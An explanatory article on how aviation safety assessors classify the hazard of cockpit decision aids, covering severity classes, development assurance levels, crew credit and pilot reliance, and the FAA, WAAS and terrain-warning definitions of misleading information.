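# How to classify the hazard of AI decision aids that pilots come to rely on

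## How does a hazard classification decide how carefully a cockpit system is built?

A cockpit decision aid gives the pilot information or a recommendation but does not itself move the aircraft or fire a weapon. Before getting an aid approved, its developer must work out how much harm it could do by failing. The resulting hazard classification determines how much effort must go into specifying, checking and testing the aid.

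Suppose a decision aid compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and proposes turns. The aircraft is flying low along a valley in cloud, with rising ground on the left and open air on the right, when a software error makes the aid display "turn left". A pilot who ignores the message is unharmed, but one who follows it may hit the hillside seconds later, even though the software did not move the controls. The safety assessor, the engineer who must rank this failure, can base the ranking on the immediate result, a wrong word on a screen, or on the crash that could follow. This choice greatly affects the work the developer must then do.

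### Listing what can fail

Civil aviation ranks failures with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), which lists each function's failure conditions and classifies them by severity. The standard account is *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), from the engineering society SAE International, which issued the first version, ARP4761, in 1996. The guidelines are voluntary. In the United States, the binding text is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for transport aeroplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply with it.

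Assessors start from a list of functions. *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a memorandum from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines a function as the behaviour designers intend, however they implement it. For example, "recommend a turn that keeps the aircraft clear of terrain" is a function, while the processor, map database and screen are means of providing it. Assessors draw up the list first for the whole aircraft and then for each system, as Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues describe in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center.

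The team then lists the failure conditions for every function. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft or its crew that results from one or more failures or errors, and assessors describe it by its effect. One function usually has several. For slowing an aircraft on the ground, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* lists loss of deceleration, reduced deceleration and inadvertent deceleration as separate failure conditions. Its worksheet gives each row a phase of flight, an effect on the aircraft and crew, a severity class and a target probability. The FAA also wants the effects on passengers, cabin crew and people working close to the aircraft. The phase of flight matters a great deal for the turn adviser, because a wrong arrow that leads to a detour in high cruise can cause a crash in the valley.

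All of this is expert judgement. The FAA describes the classification step as necessarily qualitative and asks applicants to do it early in the design, then update it as the design develops. Mbaye and colleagues criticise the guidance because, although it prescribes the fields of the table and offers examples, it gives little detail on how to identify functions or account for interactions between systems. They say the list of functions often varies with the expert who draws it up.

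Failure conditions that look minor or major on their own may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination, so the FAA asks assessors to examine each function alongside the others. For example, an assessor cannot count on a separate ground-proximity warning to catch a bad turn suggested by a decision aid if both systems read the same faulty terrain database.

### Five classes and their probability limits

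The last column that requires judgement is the severity class. The FAA uses five classes and limits how often a failure condition in each may occur.

| Severity class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work, well within the crew's abilities | About 10^-3, with no calculation expected |
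| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work; possibly injuries to occupants | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to do its tasks reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9, and never from a single failure |

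The FAA also treats a condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless other guidance classifies it differently. A crash into the hillside would count as catastrophic even with only one person on board.

The limits are averages over the life of a fleet. If 500 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 45 million hours. Over those hours, a major failure condition exactly at its limit would occur about 450 times and a hazardous one four or five times. A catastrophic one would have roughly a 4 per cent chance of occurring at all.

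The figure of 10^-9 per flight hour goes back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, and so allowed 10^-7 per hour for all system causes together. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10^-9 per hour for each. The figure therefore rests on round estimates, and the FAA warns that a calculated 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

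The FAA's first circular on classifying hazards, issued in 1982, used three categories: non-essential, essential and critical. "Essential" covered everything that British practice divided into major and hazardous. US regulation had no separate hazardous class until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since 26 September 2024.

### From severity class to development level

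The class then sets the development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously the authorities expect the system to be developed, from E (none) to A (highest). A catastrophic classification normally leads to level A, hazardous to B, major to C, minor to D and no safety effect to E. SAE's ARP4754B gives the guidelines for this step.

*ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from the engineering software maker Jama Software, describes how the safety team assigns levels in two steps. The team first gives each function a function development assurance level (FDAL) according to its most severe failure condition. It then gives each piece of hardware or software that implements the function an item development assurance level (IDAL). For the turn adviser, "recommend a turn" would have an FDAL, and the route-finding software and the electronics that draw the arrow would each have an IDAL.

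The two levels can differ. Suppose wrong advice could reach the pilot only if the route-finding software and a separately developed terrain checker both went wrong. The developer could then propose a lower level for one of them, but would have to prove in the safety analysis that the two are independent, which would be hard to do if they shared a map database.

Developers propose these levels themselves. Under the FAA's circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the applicant justifies its levels in a certification plan, and the FAA must agree to them. The circular still names the older ARP4754A as an acceptable method. The link between hazard class and level also varies between aircraft. EASA accepts level A, B or C for functions that contribute to catastrophic failure conditions on vertical take-off aircraft, depending on the aircraft's category.

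In software, the level determines how many objectives of DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, the developer has to meet. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a vendor of testing tools, gives these totals:

| Software level | Usual severity class | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

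EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* says that an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level and produce records that demonstrate this. Much of the work is traceability. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how developers link each requirement to its code, tests and test results, and show that the program contains no code beyond what the requirements call for.

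The largest step between neighbouring levels is from D to C, where the total rises from 26 to 62. An assessor who calls a failure major rather than minor therefore adds more to the list than one who calls it catastrophic rather than major. The count understates the differences between the higher levels, because higher levels also require more of the checks to be independent. Ansys, another software vendor, explains independence as verification by someone who did not produce the item being checked.

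### Losing the advice and getting it wrong

Since the worst failure condition sets the FDAL, an assessor who leaves a row out of the worksheet can set the level too low. For a decision aid, the row for wrong output is the easiest to leave out. The FAA's definition of failure includes both malfunction and loss of function, in which the system stops giving its output. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can make an aircraft lose lift. However complex its software, the system can fail in three ways: giving false alerts, giving misleading information, or losing the ability to predict. Misleading information here means wrong information that isn't flagged and that the pilot is unlikely to recognise as wrong.

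Durand and colleagues make the same separation in a notional FHA for an aircraft that uses machine learning, with "erroneous pitch angle" and "erroneous latitude" in some rows and "loss of heading" in another. A worksheet for the turn adviser might look like this, if the assessor supposes that the pilot acts on what the display shows:

| Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Plausible class |
|---|---|---|---|
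| No recommendation, with a failure flag | Low flight | Pilot returns to other instruments and the chart; more work, less margin | Minor or major |
| No recommendation, without a flag | Low flight | Pilot may take the blank display to mean that no turn is necessary | Major or worse |
| Turn towards high ground | Low flight | Aircraft may strike the ground | Catastrophic |
| Turn towards high ground | High cruise | Needless detour | Minor |

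The flag matters because it signals the pilot to stop using the aid. The FAA treats the loss of a failure warning as a separate failure condition and expects it to be classified as major unless the applicant can show otherwise. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of the failure and the missing warning must be extremely improbable, meaning a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour.

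An assessor who filled in only the first row could defend level D and 26 software objectives. Adding the third row raises the function to level A, if the assessor doesn't count on the pilot to spot the mistake. The two failures also need different engineering. A second computer that takes over when the first one stops will protect against loss, but if it runs the same program it will give the same wrong turn. To protect against misleading output, the designer needs an independent check, such as one that blanks the arrow and raises a flag whenever the proposed turn conflicts with the terrain. This check turns a catastrophic failure into a minor or major one, but the function will be lost more often.

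### Why software gets a level and no failure rate

The method uses many probabilities, but it gives software a letter because software does not wear out or break at random as hardware parts do. Engineers can count how many hardware parts fail in a million hours. A programming mistake, however, is present in every copy from the first day, and it produces the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and internal conditions recur.

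Testing cannot easily supply the missing number either. One test rig running day and night would take about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. More fundamentally, the FAA says that engineers may be unable to determine every state a complex or highly integrated system can enter, or may face an impractical number of tests. The agency therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to establish adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The required rigor depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction or loss could be.

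Tables such as Rapita Systems' list a rate of 10^-9 beside level A and 10^-7 beside level B. These rates apply to the failure condition at the level of the aircraft, not to the software itself. Developing a program to level A does not by itself show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

Machine learning makes this arrangement somewhat harder to apply, because a learned model may have millions of parameters that come from training data, and developers cannot trace each one to a requirement. Durand and colleagues propose that the applicant follow the processes for the assigned level and also estimate the model's probability of failure across its intended operating conditions. This would reintroduce a failure rate, but the rate would be only as reliable as the match between the test data and real flying. Durand and colleagues note that EASA regards such an estimate as necessary but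 not sufficient.

Rigour is also limited for any kind of software because it only gives confidence that the system meets its requirements, and those depend on the FHA. Mbaye and colleagues point out that a poor FHA can lead to the wrong requirements and so to poor safety, even when engineers test the system rigorously.

### No class for advice

None of the five severity definitions depends on whether a system commands or advises, or on whether a rule requires it. The FAA observes that position lights, which are required, may have only minor failure conditions, while automatic flight systems, which are not, may have catastrophic ones. Military standards do classify software partly by how much control it has, and the FAA's guidance on displays suggests severity classes for particular wrong readings, but a functional hazard assessment (FHA) has no separate category for advisory systems.

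The turn adviser can still receive a low hazard class through the effect column. The FAA counts the crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it as an alleviating factor, though it also tells applicants to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all.

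## Why do systems that only advise often receive a low classification?

Crew credit is a lower severity class that an assessor grants a system by assuming that the crew will detect a failure and respond correctly in time. Many kinds of system receive it, but it matters most for decision aids because a wrong recommendation does no harm until a pilot acts on it.

The FAA's circular on system design contains the pieces of an argument for classifying such aids low, though it doesn't assemble them. The version below is a reconstruction from practice:

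1. The aid moves nothing. It cannot turn the aircraft or fire a weapon.
2. The pilot decides whether to act on its advice.
3. The pilot has other information, such as instruments, charts, the view outside and air traffic control.
4. The pilot will therefore notice bad advice in time and reject it.
5. So bad advice costs some attention and some safety margin, and its effect is at worst minor or major.

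A low classification is correct for many aids that only advise. For example, an aid that suggests cruising altitudes to save fuel might wrongly propose 31,000 feet when 37,000 would be better. The crew must ask a controller before changing altitude, and the controller will refuse if other traffic is in the way. Over the next hour the gauges will show less fuel than the flight plan predicted, and the crew can climb again or land early. The FAA gives "routine flight plan changes" as an example of the slight extra work that makes a failure condition minor, and this error fits that description well.

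Defenders of low classification can also argue that a higher one would keep some useful aids out of the cockpit, leaving pilots to do the same work by hand and make mistakes of their own. If assessors treated every aid as though pilots obeyed it blindly, they might class the altitude aid's error as major instead of minor. Its maker would then have to meet the software objectives for level C, which has more than twice as many as level D. Similar reasoning lies behind the rules that confine electronic flight bags, the tablets that replace paper charts, to low-severity functions.

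### Where crew credit enters the assessment

In a civil assessment, the argument appears in the effect column, where the crew's ability to recognise a failure can count as an alleviating factor (premise 4). The FAA's one other example of an alleviating factor is a system that performs a similar function and is unaffected by the failure (close to premise 3). For the turn adviser in the valley, an assessor who accepts both factors can replace "aircraft may strike the ground" with "pilot sees that the arrow conflicts with the chart and ignores it". This lowers the row's classification from catastrophic to major or minor.

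The FAA attaches conditions to this step. Crew action should not stand in for appropriate system design, and applicants must also consider the effects of relying too much on the crew. When compliance depends on the crew recognising something and responding, the applicant should verify three things:

- The system really provides the indications that the crew is supposed to notice, whatever the cause, phase of flight or operating conditions.
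- The crew will in fact recognise them.
- There is a reasonable expectation that the crew can complete the required actions successfully and in time.

The applicant verifies the crew responses it assumes by consulting engineers, pilots and human factors specialists. It also considers service experience and what would happen if the crew acted wrongly or not at all. Complex situations may need simulator or flight tests. The response must not demand exceptional skill or strength, or jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. The flight manual must include every crew action that the applicant used to justify the hazard class.

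These checks suit a failure that triggers a warning better than they suit wrong advice. If a hydraulic pump fails and a light comes on, the applicant can test the light and watch whether pilots see it. A wrong arrow looks like a right one and triggers no light, so the applicant has no indication to verify unless the chart, the terrain display or the view outside counts as one. The other two checks must then cover the whole task of comparing the advice with those sources, and showing that pilots will do this reliably is much harder than showing that they will notice a light. The FAA accepts that the aircraft's own behaviour can reveal a problem, as when buffeting warns of a stall, but pilots can't feel the difference between a smooth turn towards a hidden hill and any other smooth turn.

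The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate how often crews will make mistakes, so once an applicant has passed the checks, the credit for crew action is all or nothing. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the corrective action. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating the probability of human error and judged the qualitative methods unsatisfactory.

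A low classification can depend heavily on the assumption that pilots will catch wrong advice. Suppose that the turn adviser is classified as major and gives a wrong turn once per 100,000 hours of low flight, the limit for that class. If pilots miss one wrong turn in ten, and each miss ends in a crash, there will be one crash per million hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. To stay within that limit, pilots could miss no more than one wrong turn in 10,000, and no practical simulator trial could establish such a low rate.

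The FAA's requirement to consider a late or missing response gives assessors a way to expose the problem. An assessor can fill in the row for wrong advice twice, first assuming the pilot rejects the advice and then assuming the pilot follows it. The altitude aid is classified as minor both times, or perhaps major the second time. The turn adviser goes from minor to catastrophic, so its classification depends almost entirely on whether the assessor believes the pilot will follow the wrong advice.

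The FAA says that when an applicant cannot validate an assumption this important, the analysis or the design should be more conservative. Alternatively, the applicant can show that the conclusion doesn't change when the assumption does, but for the turn adviser it does change. The FAA may also treat a condition as an unsafe operating condition if it becomes severe when the crew fails to act. The design must then give the crew timely information about the condition, so the turn adviser would need some way to warn the pilot that its advice was wrong.

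### Authority to reject advice and ability to reject it

Premise 1 is true of every decision aid, but it has little bearing on severity. The FAA defines a failure condition by its "direct or consequential effect" and asks applicants to trace the crew actions they expect after a failure. A pilot who turns left because the aid's arrow points left is using the aid as its designer intended. If the arrow is wrong and the plane crashes, the crash is a consequence of the wrong arrow, even though the pilot moved the controls.

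Premise 2 is also true, but assessors can read too much into it. That a pilot has the authority to reject advice is a fact about rules and responsibilities. Whether the pilot has the time, information and habit to reject it is a fact about what happens in the cockpit. The low classification in step 5 follows only if the pilot has all three, because a right that nobody exercises prevents no crashes. The two example aids give the pilot the same authority and very different chances of using it:

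| What the pilot needs | Altitude aid in cruise | Turn adviser in a valley in cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to reject | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Many minutes | Seconds |
| Independent information | Fuel gauges, flight plan, controller | Chart and terrain display, which may share the aid's database |
| Habit of checking | Routine fuel checks | Depends on training, workload and past experience of the aid |

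Premise 3 concerns the information. Even when the other sources are independent, the pilot has to combine them, and designers build decision aids largely because combining them takes effort. A pilot who could work out the safe turn from a chart in two seconds would have little need for the turn adviser. An aid that combines more sources is also harder to check, because the pilot must repeat more of its work.

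Premise 4 adds the time limit, and the usual assumptions about how quickly pilots respond are optimistic. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviews FAA guidance for flight tests that allows about one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. The guidance is meant for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. GAMA takes up a criticism from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by JATR, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. The panel observed that manufacturers seemed to treat the figures as a design assumption, expecting any pilot to respond correctly within four seconds.

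The panel found no studies to support the official times. FAA experiments with private and other general aviation pilots recorded delays of many seconds, and in some cases many minutes. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found times much longer than the guidance gives, even for events the pilots expected. At 200 knots an aircraft covers about 100 metres a second, so the turn adviser's pilot would travel 400 metres in the assumed four seconds and 1.5 kilometres in fifteen. The experiments dealt with malfunctions and abnormal events, so their figures do not apply directly to bad advice. Pilots probably take longer to doubt a plausible arrow, because nothing about it looks abnormal.

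Pilots do sometimes reject a system's instructions. In November 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the aircraft's monitoring system then displayed many alerts with actions for the crew to carry out. It often directed them to repeat the same actions, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly out of balance. The crew eventually set the list aside, worked out what was still functioning and landed safely. This supports premise 4 for a skilled crew with time to think. However, this crew dealt with the alerts for more than 90 minutes and had plenty of evidence that something was badly wrong, while the pilot in the valley has neither the time nor the evidence.

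Pilots' habits are harder to establish than the time or information they have, because pilots in a test know that someone is watching them and may expect a trick. Mosier and colleagues treat complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, as problems related to trust. Experiments have measured how often pilots follow wrong advice.

The hazard classification of a system on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots' responses that proved wrong in service. The system, MCAS, was not a decision aid, because it moved part of the tail by itself. Boeing classified its unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it promptly. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The NTSB found that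 pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed in the two crashes, which killed 346 people, or on an earlier flight with the same fault.

From this, the NTSB argued more broadly that a hazard class may be wrong if the manufacturer assumes the crew will respond correctly without examining everything they will see and hear. It asked the FAA to develop tools for validating such assumptions. According to the FAA (2022), a special committee on certification similarly found that safety assessments could take better account of how people and machines interact.

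Methods for assessing how pilots will respond have been slow to develop. GAMA wrote in 2023 that no guidance explained how to validate the human factors assumptions in a hazard assessment. It asked for trials with representative pilots, and for more thorough validation when a task is critical or a design is new. Its working group has since sent regulators a report on anticipating crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). According to FlightGlobal, EASA has proposed a structured method that covers how crews recognise and diagnose a failure. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, lists a draft report on human considerations in these assessments on the page for its *WG-63 SG-2* subgroup, with a target date of 30 June 2026.

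### When reliance changes after approval

Better validation would still show only how pilots behaved when the authority approved the aid. Their reliance on it, meaning the extent to which they act on its outputs without checking them independently, can grow afterwards.

Suppose the turn adviser's major classification was justified when it entered service. Each crew then had two pilots, one flying and the other following the route on a chart and confirming each turn aloud. In simulator trials, these crews caught every wrong arrow. A few years later, the operator removes the spoken confirmation from the checklist because it slows the crew down. The second pilot takes on radio and sensor work during low flight and looks at the chart less often. Then the operator moves to a single pilot, who has nobody to confirm the turns with.

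Trust would probably grow even without these changes, because the aid is nearly always right. A pilot who flew 800 hours a year for 30 years, all at low level, would log 24,000 hours. If the aid gives one wrong turn per 100,000 hours, about four in five such pilots would never see one. They would have checked the arrow thousands of times without ever needing to reject it. With a more reliable aid, pilots would get even less practice at rejecting wrong turns, so an assessor cannot assume that reliability and crew credit will improve together.

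The software and its failure rate stay the same throughout, and the worksheet still lists the hazard as "major". But the severity has changed, because it depended on a cross-check that pilots no longer do.

The approval process has few points at which anyone would notice that crews no longer perform the actions a classification depends on. The FAA expects a fresh look at the safety assessment when somebody modifies the aircraft, but deleting a line from an airline's checklist doesn't count as a modification. Even a design change may not prompt a review of the crew's actions. GAMA repeats the JATR panel's complaint that the guidance on changed products doesn't explicitly consider crew roles, procedures and training when deciding whether a change is substantial. The flight manual offers some protection because it must include the crew actions behind the classification, so an operator that drops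 one can see that it is departing from the manual. The manual offers less protection when pilots still say "confirmed" but have stopped looking at the chart.

Experience in service could fill the gap. For new systems with little data, the FAA describes starting with a conservative analysis and using later data to relax it, for example by lengthening the interval between checks. When pilots' reliance grows, service data would instead need to raise a classification that has become too low. EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* comes closer to this by giving manufacturers of large aeroplanes guidance on analysing reported occurrences in which human interventions led, or could lead, to unsafe conditions. But this analysis can begin only after someone reports an occurrence, and a pilot who accepts a correct arrow without looking at the chart has nothing to report, even though the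 same pilot would have accepted a wrong one.

GAMA recommends telling operators and training providers what the hazard assessment assumed about pilots, and encouraging operators to watch for early signs that those assumptions no longer hold. For the turn adviser, an operator could record how quickly pilots accept each arrow and how often they reject one. It could also insert an occasional wrong arrow into routine simulator training without telling the crew. If crews caught every wrong arrow at approval but only 70% five years later, the manufacturer has grounds to withdraw the crew credit and reclassify the failure before an accident.

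## When does misleading information count as hazardous?

Crew credit depends on pilots noticing that something is wrong, so an assessor must separate the errors pilots will notice from those they will believe. The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), an advisory circular on cockpit screens in transport aeroplanes, makes this distinction in its chapter on safety. It separates erroneous data that is flagged or easy for the crew to detect from erroneous data that is difficult or impossible to detect, which the crew assumes is correct.

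The FAA calls an error misleading only if the crew does not detect it because it looks credible in the circumstances. An altimeter that reads 3,000 metres on a seaside runway is wrong but not misleading, because the crew would notice the error. A reading 150 metres too high during a descent through cloud is misleading, though it might not be on a clear day, when the pilot can see how close the ground is.

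"Misleading" thus describes how an error looks to the crew, and the assessor must still work out how much harm it could do. The FAA lists the effects to consider:

- The crew may lose control of the aircraft's attitude, speed or path, fly into terrain, exceed the aircraft's structural or speed limits, or run out of runway.
- The crew may shut down a healthy engine in response to the failure of another, or fail to notice a large loss of thrust.
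- The crew may mismanage other aircraft systems.
- Workload may rise, and the crew may cope less well with bad conditions.
- The crew may lose track of where the aircraft is or what state its systems are in.
- Automatic systems may misbehave if the crew controls them through the display.

Several of these effects result from the pilots' own actions, such as shutting down a healthy engine because they believed a wrong reading.

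### How the FAA rates particular wrong readings

The circular includes tables of example classifications from aircraft the FAA had already certified. The selection below compares the loss of each kind of information with misleading information of the same kind.

| Information | Class if the crew loses it | Class if it is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (pitch and roll), both primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
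| Barometric altitude, both primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Engine indications, more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Navigation information, both pilots | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Vertical speed, both pilots | Major | Major |
| Crew alerts | Major | Major, sometimes worse |
| Weather radar | No example | Major |
| Flightcrew procedures | No example | Major to catastrophic |

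In each pair, misleading information has the same class as lost information or a higher one. The attitude row shows why. Pilots who see both primary displays go blank turn to the standby instrument, but if both displays show the same false horizon, nothing prompts the pilots to look elsewhere, and in cloud they may bank the aircraft to level the false horizon. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is also catastrophic because the pilots have no other attitude display to use.

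The hazard class also depends on how many correct readings remain for comparison. A false attitude reading on one primary display is hazardous, but it becomes catastrophic if the standby has also failed, because the crew may be unable to tell which display is correct. The FAA lists misleading airspeed on both primary displays as catastrophic when the crew has also lost the stall or overspeed warning. A separate warning can therefore make a false reading less severe, if the warning still works when the reading fails.

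The engine row is the most useful precedent for decision aids because the harm comes entirely from what the pilots believe. Crews set take-off thrust by watching an indicator. If it reads too high, the engines are producing less thrust than the crew thinks. The aircraft then accelerates more slowly than the take-off calculation assumed, so it may run off the end of the runway at high speed or hit an obstacle after leaving the ground. The table puts this error in the highest hazard class, even though it assumes an automatic control that keeps the engine itself within safe limits. In a footnote, the FAA says the error "can lead directly to a catastrophe" and that the agency has debated and upheld the classification many times.

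The FAA rates misleading weather radar as only major and gives no reason. Crews usually use radar to plan a route around storms some distance ahead, so they probably have time to find out that the picture is wrong. The rating covers only the display part of the radar system.

The procedures row is the one most like a decision aid's advice, since a displayed procedure is an instruction to the crew. It has the widest range of hazard classes in the tables, and the FAA says the class depends on the procedure and the situation. A checklist that puts two cabin switches in the wrong order might be classed as major at most, while one that directs a crew to shut down the only working engine could be catastrophic.

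These are examples, and the FAA must still agree to the classes for each new design. It says a display with more functions, or with fewer operational safeguards, may need a higher class. A draft revision, Change 1 to the FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays*, leaves the tables and their footnotes unchanged. It clarifies what pilots may remove from a cluttered display and updates references, including those to the newer circular on system design. The FAA still lists the 2014 edition as active.

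### A dispute over the word "misleading"

An industry working group drafted much of this material for the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which advises the FAA on new rules. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplane and Engine (TAE) Issues Area Meeting Minutes* (2006), the group had discussed the definition of "misleading information" at length. Clark Badie of Honeywell, who co-chaired the group, and Steve Boyd of the FAA gave the committee examples of how complex and controversial the issues were. The minutes do not give the rival definitions. The committee approved the draft with no votes against, and the draft defines the term in almost the same words as the 2014 circular.

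In its covering letter, the group answered a request from a government and industry safety team for displays that detect and remove misleading attitude, airspeed and altitude information. The group said it took "misleading" to mean "incorrect" in this case. It probably had little choice, because under its own definition information stops being misleading once a monitor detects it, so no monitor could remove misleading information. The group also warned that equipment cannot always determine which of two conflicting sources is wrong.

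A second disagreement in the letter concerned consequences. Engine specialists from the Aerospace Industries Association wanted misleading indications on more than one engine to be "extremely improbable", or about 10^-9 per flight hour. The working group kept the looser "extremely remote", about 10^-7, arguing that displays had improved, that engine controls had become automatic and that recent certifications had accepted this figure. The two groups agreed on what "misleading" meant, but their limits differed by a factor of about 100. By 2014 the FAA had adopted the specialists' position. It had also raised the hazard rating of misleading procedures to a range that reaches "catastrophic". The draft had put them at "remote", no higher than other minor display items.

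The draft also said that severity can be hard to determine when assessors are unsure how likely a crew is to detect a failure that the system has missed. The FAA dropped this sentence from the 2014 edition but kept the advice to confirm doubtful classifications in a laboratory, simulator or flight test.

### An error limit, a time limit and a probability

Satellite navigation has a more exact concept, hazardously misleading information (HMI). The *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008) describes how the US government applies it. WAAS uses ground stations to measure errors in GPS signals and broadcasts corrections by satellite, so that aircraft can follow vertical guidance down to 200 feet above the touchdown point.

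The receiver in the aircraft compares two limits on position error. The alert limit is the largest error allowed for the current operation. The protection level is a bound on the receiver's error, and the receiver calculates it from WAAS data using a method in RTCA DO-229, the industry standard for these receivers. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver alerts the pilot that the operation is unavailable.

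HMI exists when three things are true at once:

- The true position error is larger than the protection level.
- It stays larger for longer than the permitted time-to-alert, which is 6.2 seconds for the system as a whole and 10 seconds for approaches with lateral guidance only.
- The pilot receives no alert.

Suppose an aircraft is flying an approach with a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres, and its receiver calculates a protection level of 25 metres. An error of 20 metres is within the protection level. An error of 30 metres that lasts ten seconds without an alert is hazardously misleading information (HMI), even though it is below the alert limit. If the protection level rises to 45 metres, which is above the alert limit, the receiver withdraws the approach, even if the true error is small.

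HMI in this sense is a false assurance about accuracy. The receiver cannot detect HMI alone, because that would require its true position, so WAAS must keep the error bounds valid under all flight conditions.

The same standard's glossary defines HMI differently, requiring the error to exceed the user's "particular tolerance for error in the current application". If that tolerance is the alert limit, the 30-metre error no longer counts. The glossary definition is narrower because, as long as the receiver gives no alert, the protection level is no larger than the alert limit, so any error beyond the alert limit also exceeds the protection level. The tolerance varies greatly between operations. The FAA's *WAAS Terms and Definitions* gives a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres for the more precise kind of approach and 556 metres for another. A 100-metre error would be dangerous in the first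 case and acceptable in the second.

The allowed probability of HMI is 10^-7 per hour en route, or 10^-7 per approach, counting an approach as 150 seconds. This is the usual limit for a hazardous failure condition, and the *WAAS Performance Standard* justifies it on the grounds that a wrong position could take the aircraft outside the airspace that planners keep clear of obstacles. The approach limit is less strict per hour, because an hour contains 24 periods of 150 seconds and an aircraft that flew approaches continuously could accumulate a risk of 2.4 × 10^-6 per hour.

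Strict protection against HMI also makes a system available less often. By 2008, WAAS had never shown a vertical error above 12 metres in service, well within the 35 metres allowed for approaches down to 200 feet. Yet those approaches were available over only about 90 per cent of the contiguous United States, because elsewhere the calculated error bound was too large. The designers accepted frequent loss of function to make misleading information rare. Blanking the turn adviser's arrow whenever a monitor flags it as possibly wrong makes the same trade-off.

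### A narrower meaning in terrain warning

Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. The FAA's equipment standard TSO-C151c, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2012), defined hazardously misleading information (HMI) as an incorrect depiction of the terrain threat relative to the aircraft during an alert, excluding source data. The definition doesn't specify a distance, time or probability.

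The definition's two restrictions exclude a lot of misleading information. Showing a valley where there is a mountain does not count as HMI until an alert begins, even if the pilot has been steering by the display for several minutes. An error in the stored height of a hill does not count either, because the terrain database is source data. If the turn adviser used this definition, an arrow that pointed at a hillside because of a bad map would not count as HMI, but the same arrow might count if a programming error caused it, even though the aircraft would hit the hillside in both cases.

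In the 2012 standard, hazardously misleading information (HMI) from a malfunctioning terrain computer was a major failure condition, so "hazardously" does not refer to the "hazardous" severity class. The FAA's 2017 revision, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (TSO-C151d), replaced HMI with "misleading information" in the classification paragraph. The new wording is broader because it does not require an alert to be under way. But the paragraph still covers only malfunctions of the terrain computer, so a wrong hill height in the database probably remains outside it.

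### What the definitions have in common

The three approaches use four criteria between them, but with different weight.

| Criterion | Cockpit displays | Satellite navigation | Terrain warning, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of error | None fixed; the information must be incorrect | Larger than the protection level | None fixed; the depiction must be incorrect |
| Detectability | The crew does not notice, because the information looks credible | The receiver gives no alert | Not part of the definition |
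| Time | Duration may reduce severity | Longer than the time-to-alert | Only during an alert |
| Consequence if believed | Assessed for each function and flight phase | Built into the limits through obstacle clearance | Set by the classification paragraph |

For decision aids, the most important part of the definition is how it treats detectability. In satellite navigation, an error counts as undetected if the equipment fails to announce it, even if an alert pilot could look out of the window and see that the position is wrong. Under the display circular, however, an error that the crew would find obvious is not misleading, so an assessor can remove a failure from the misleading category by assuming an observant crew.

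### Which criteria apply to a recommendation

The consequence criterion applies to recommendations with little change. An assessor can ask what happens if the pilot follows a bad recommendation to turn just as easily as what happens if the pilot trusts a faulty altimeter.

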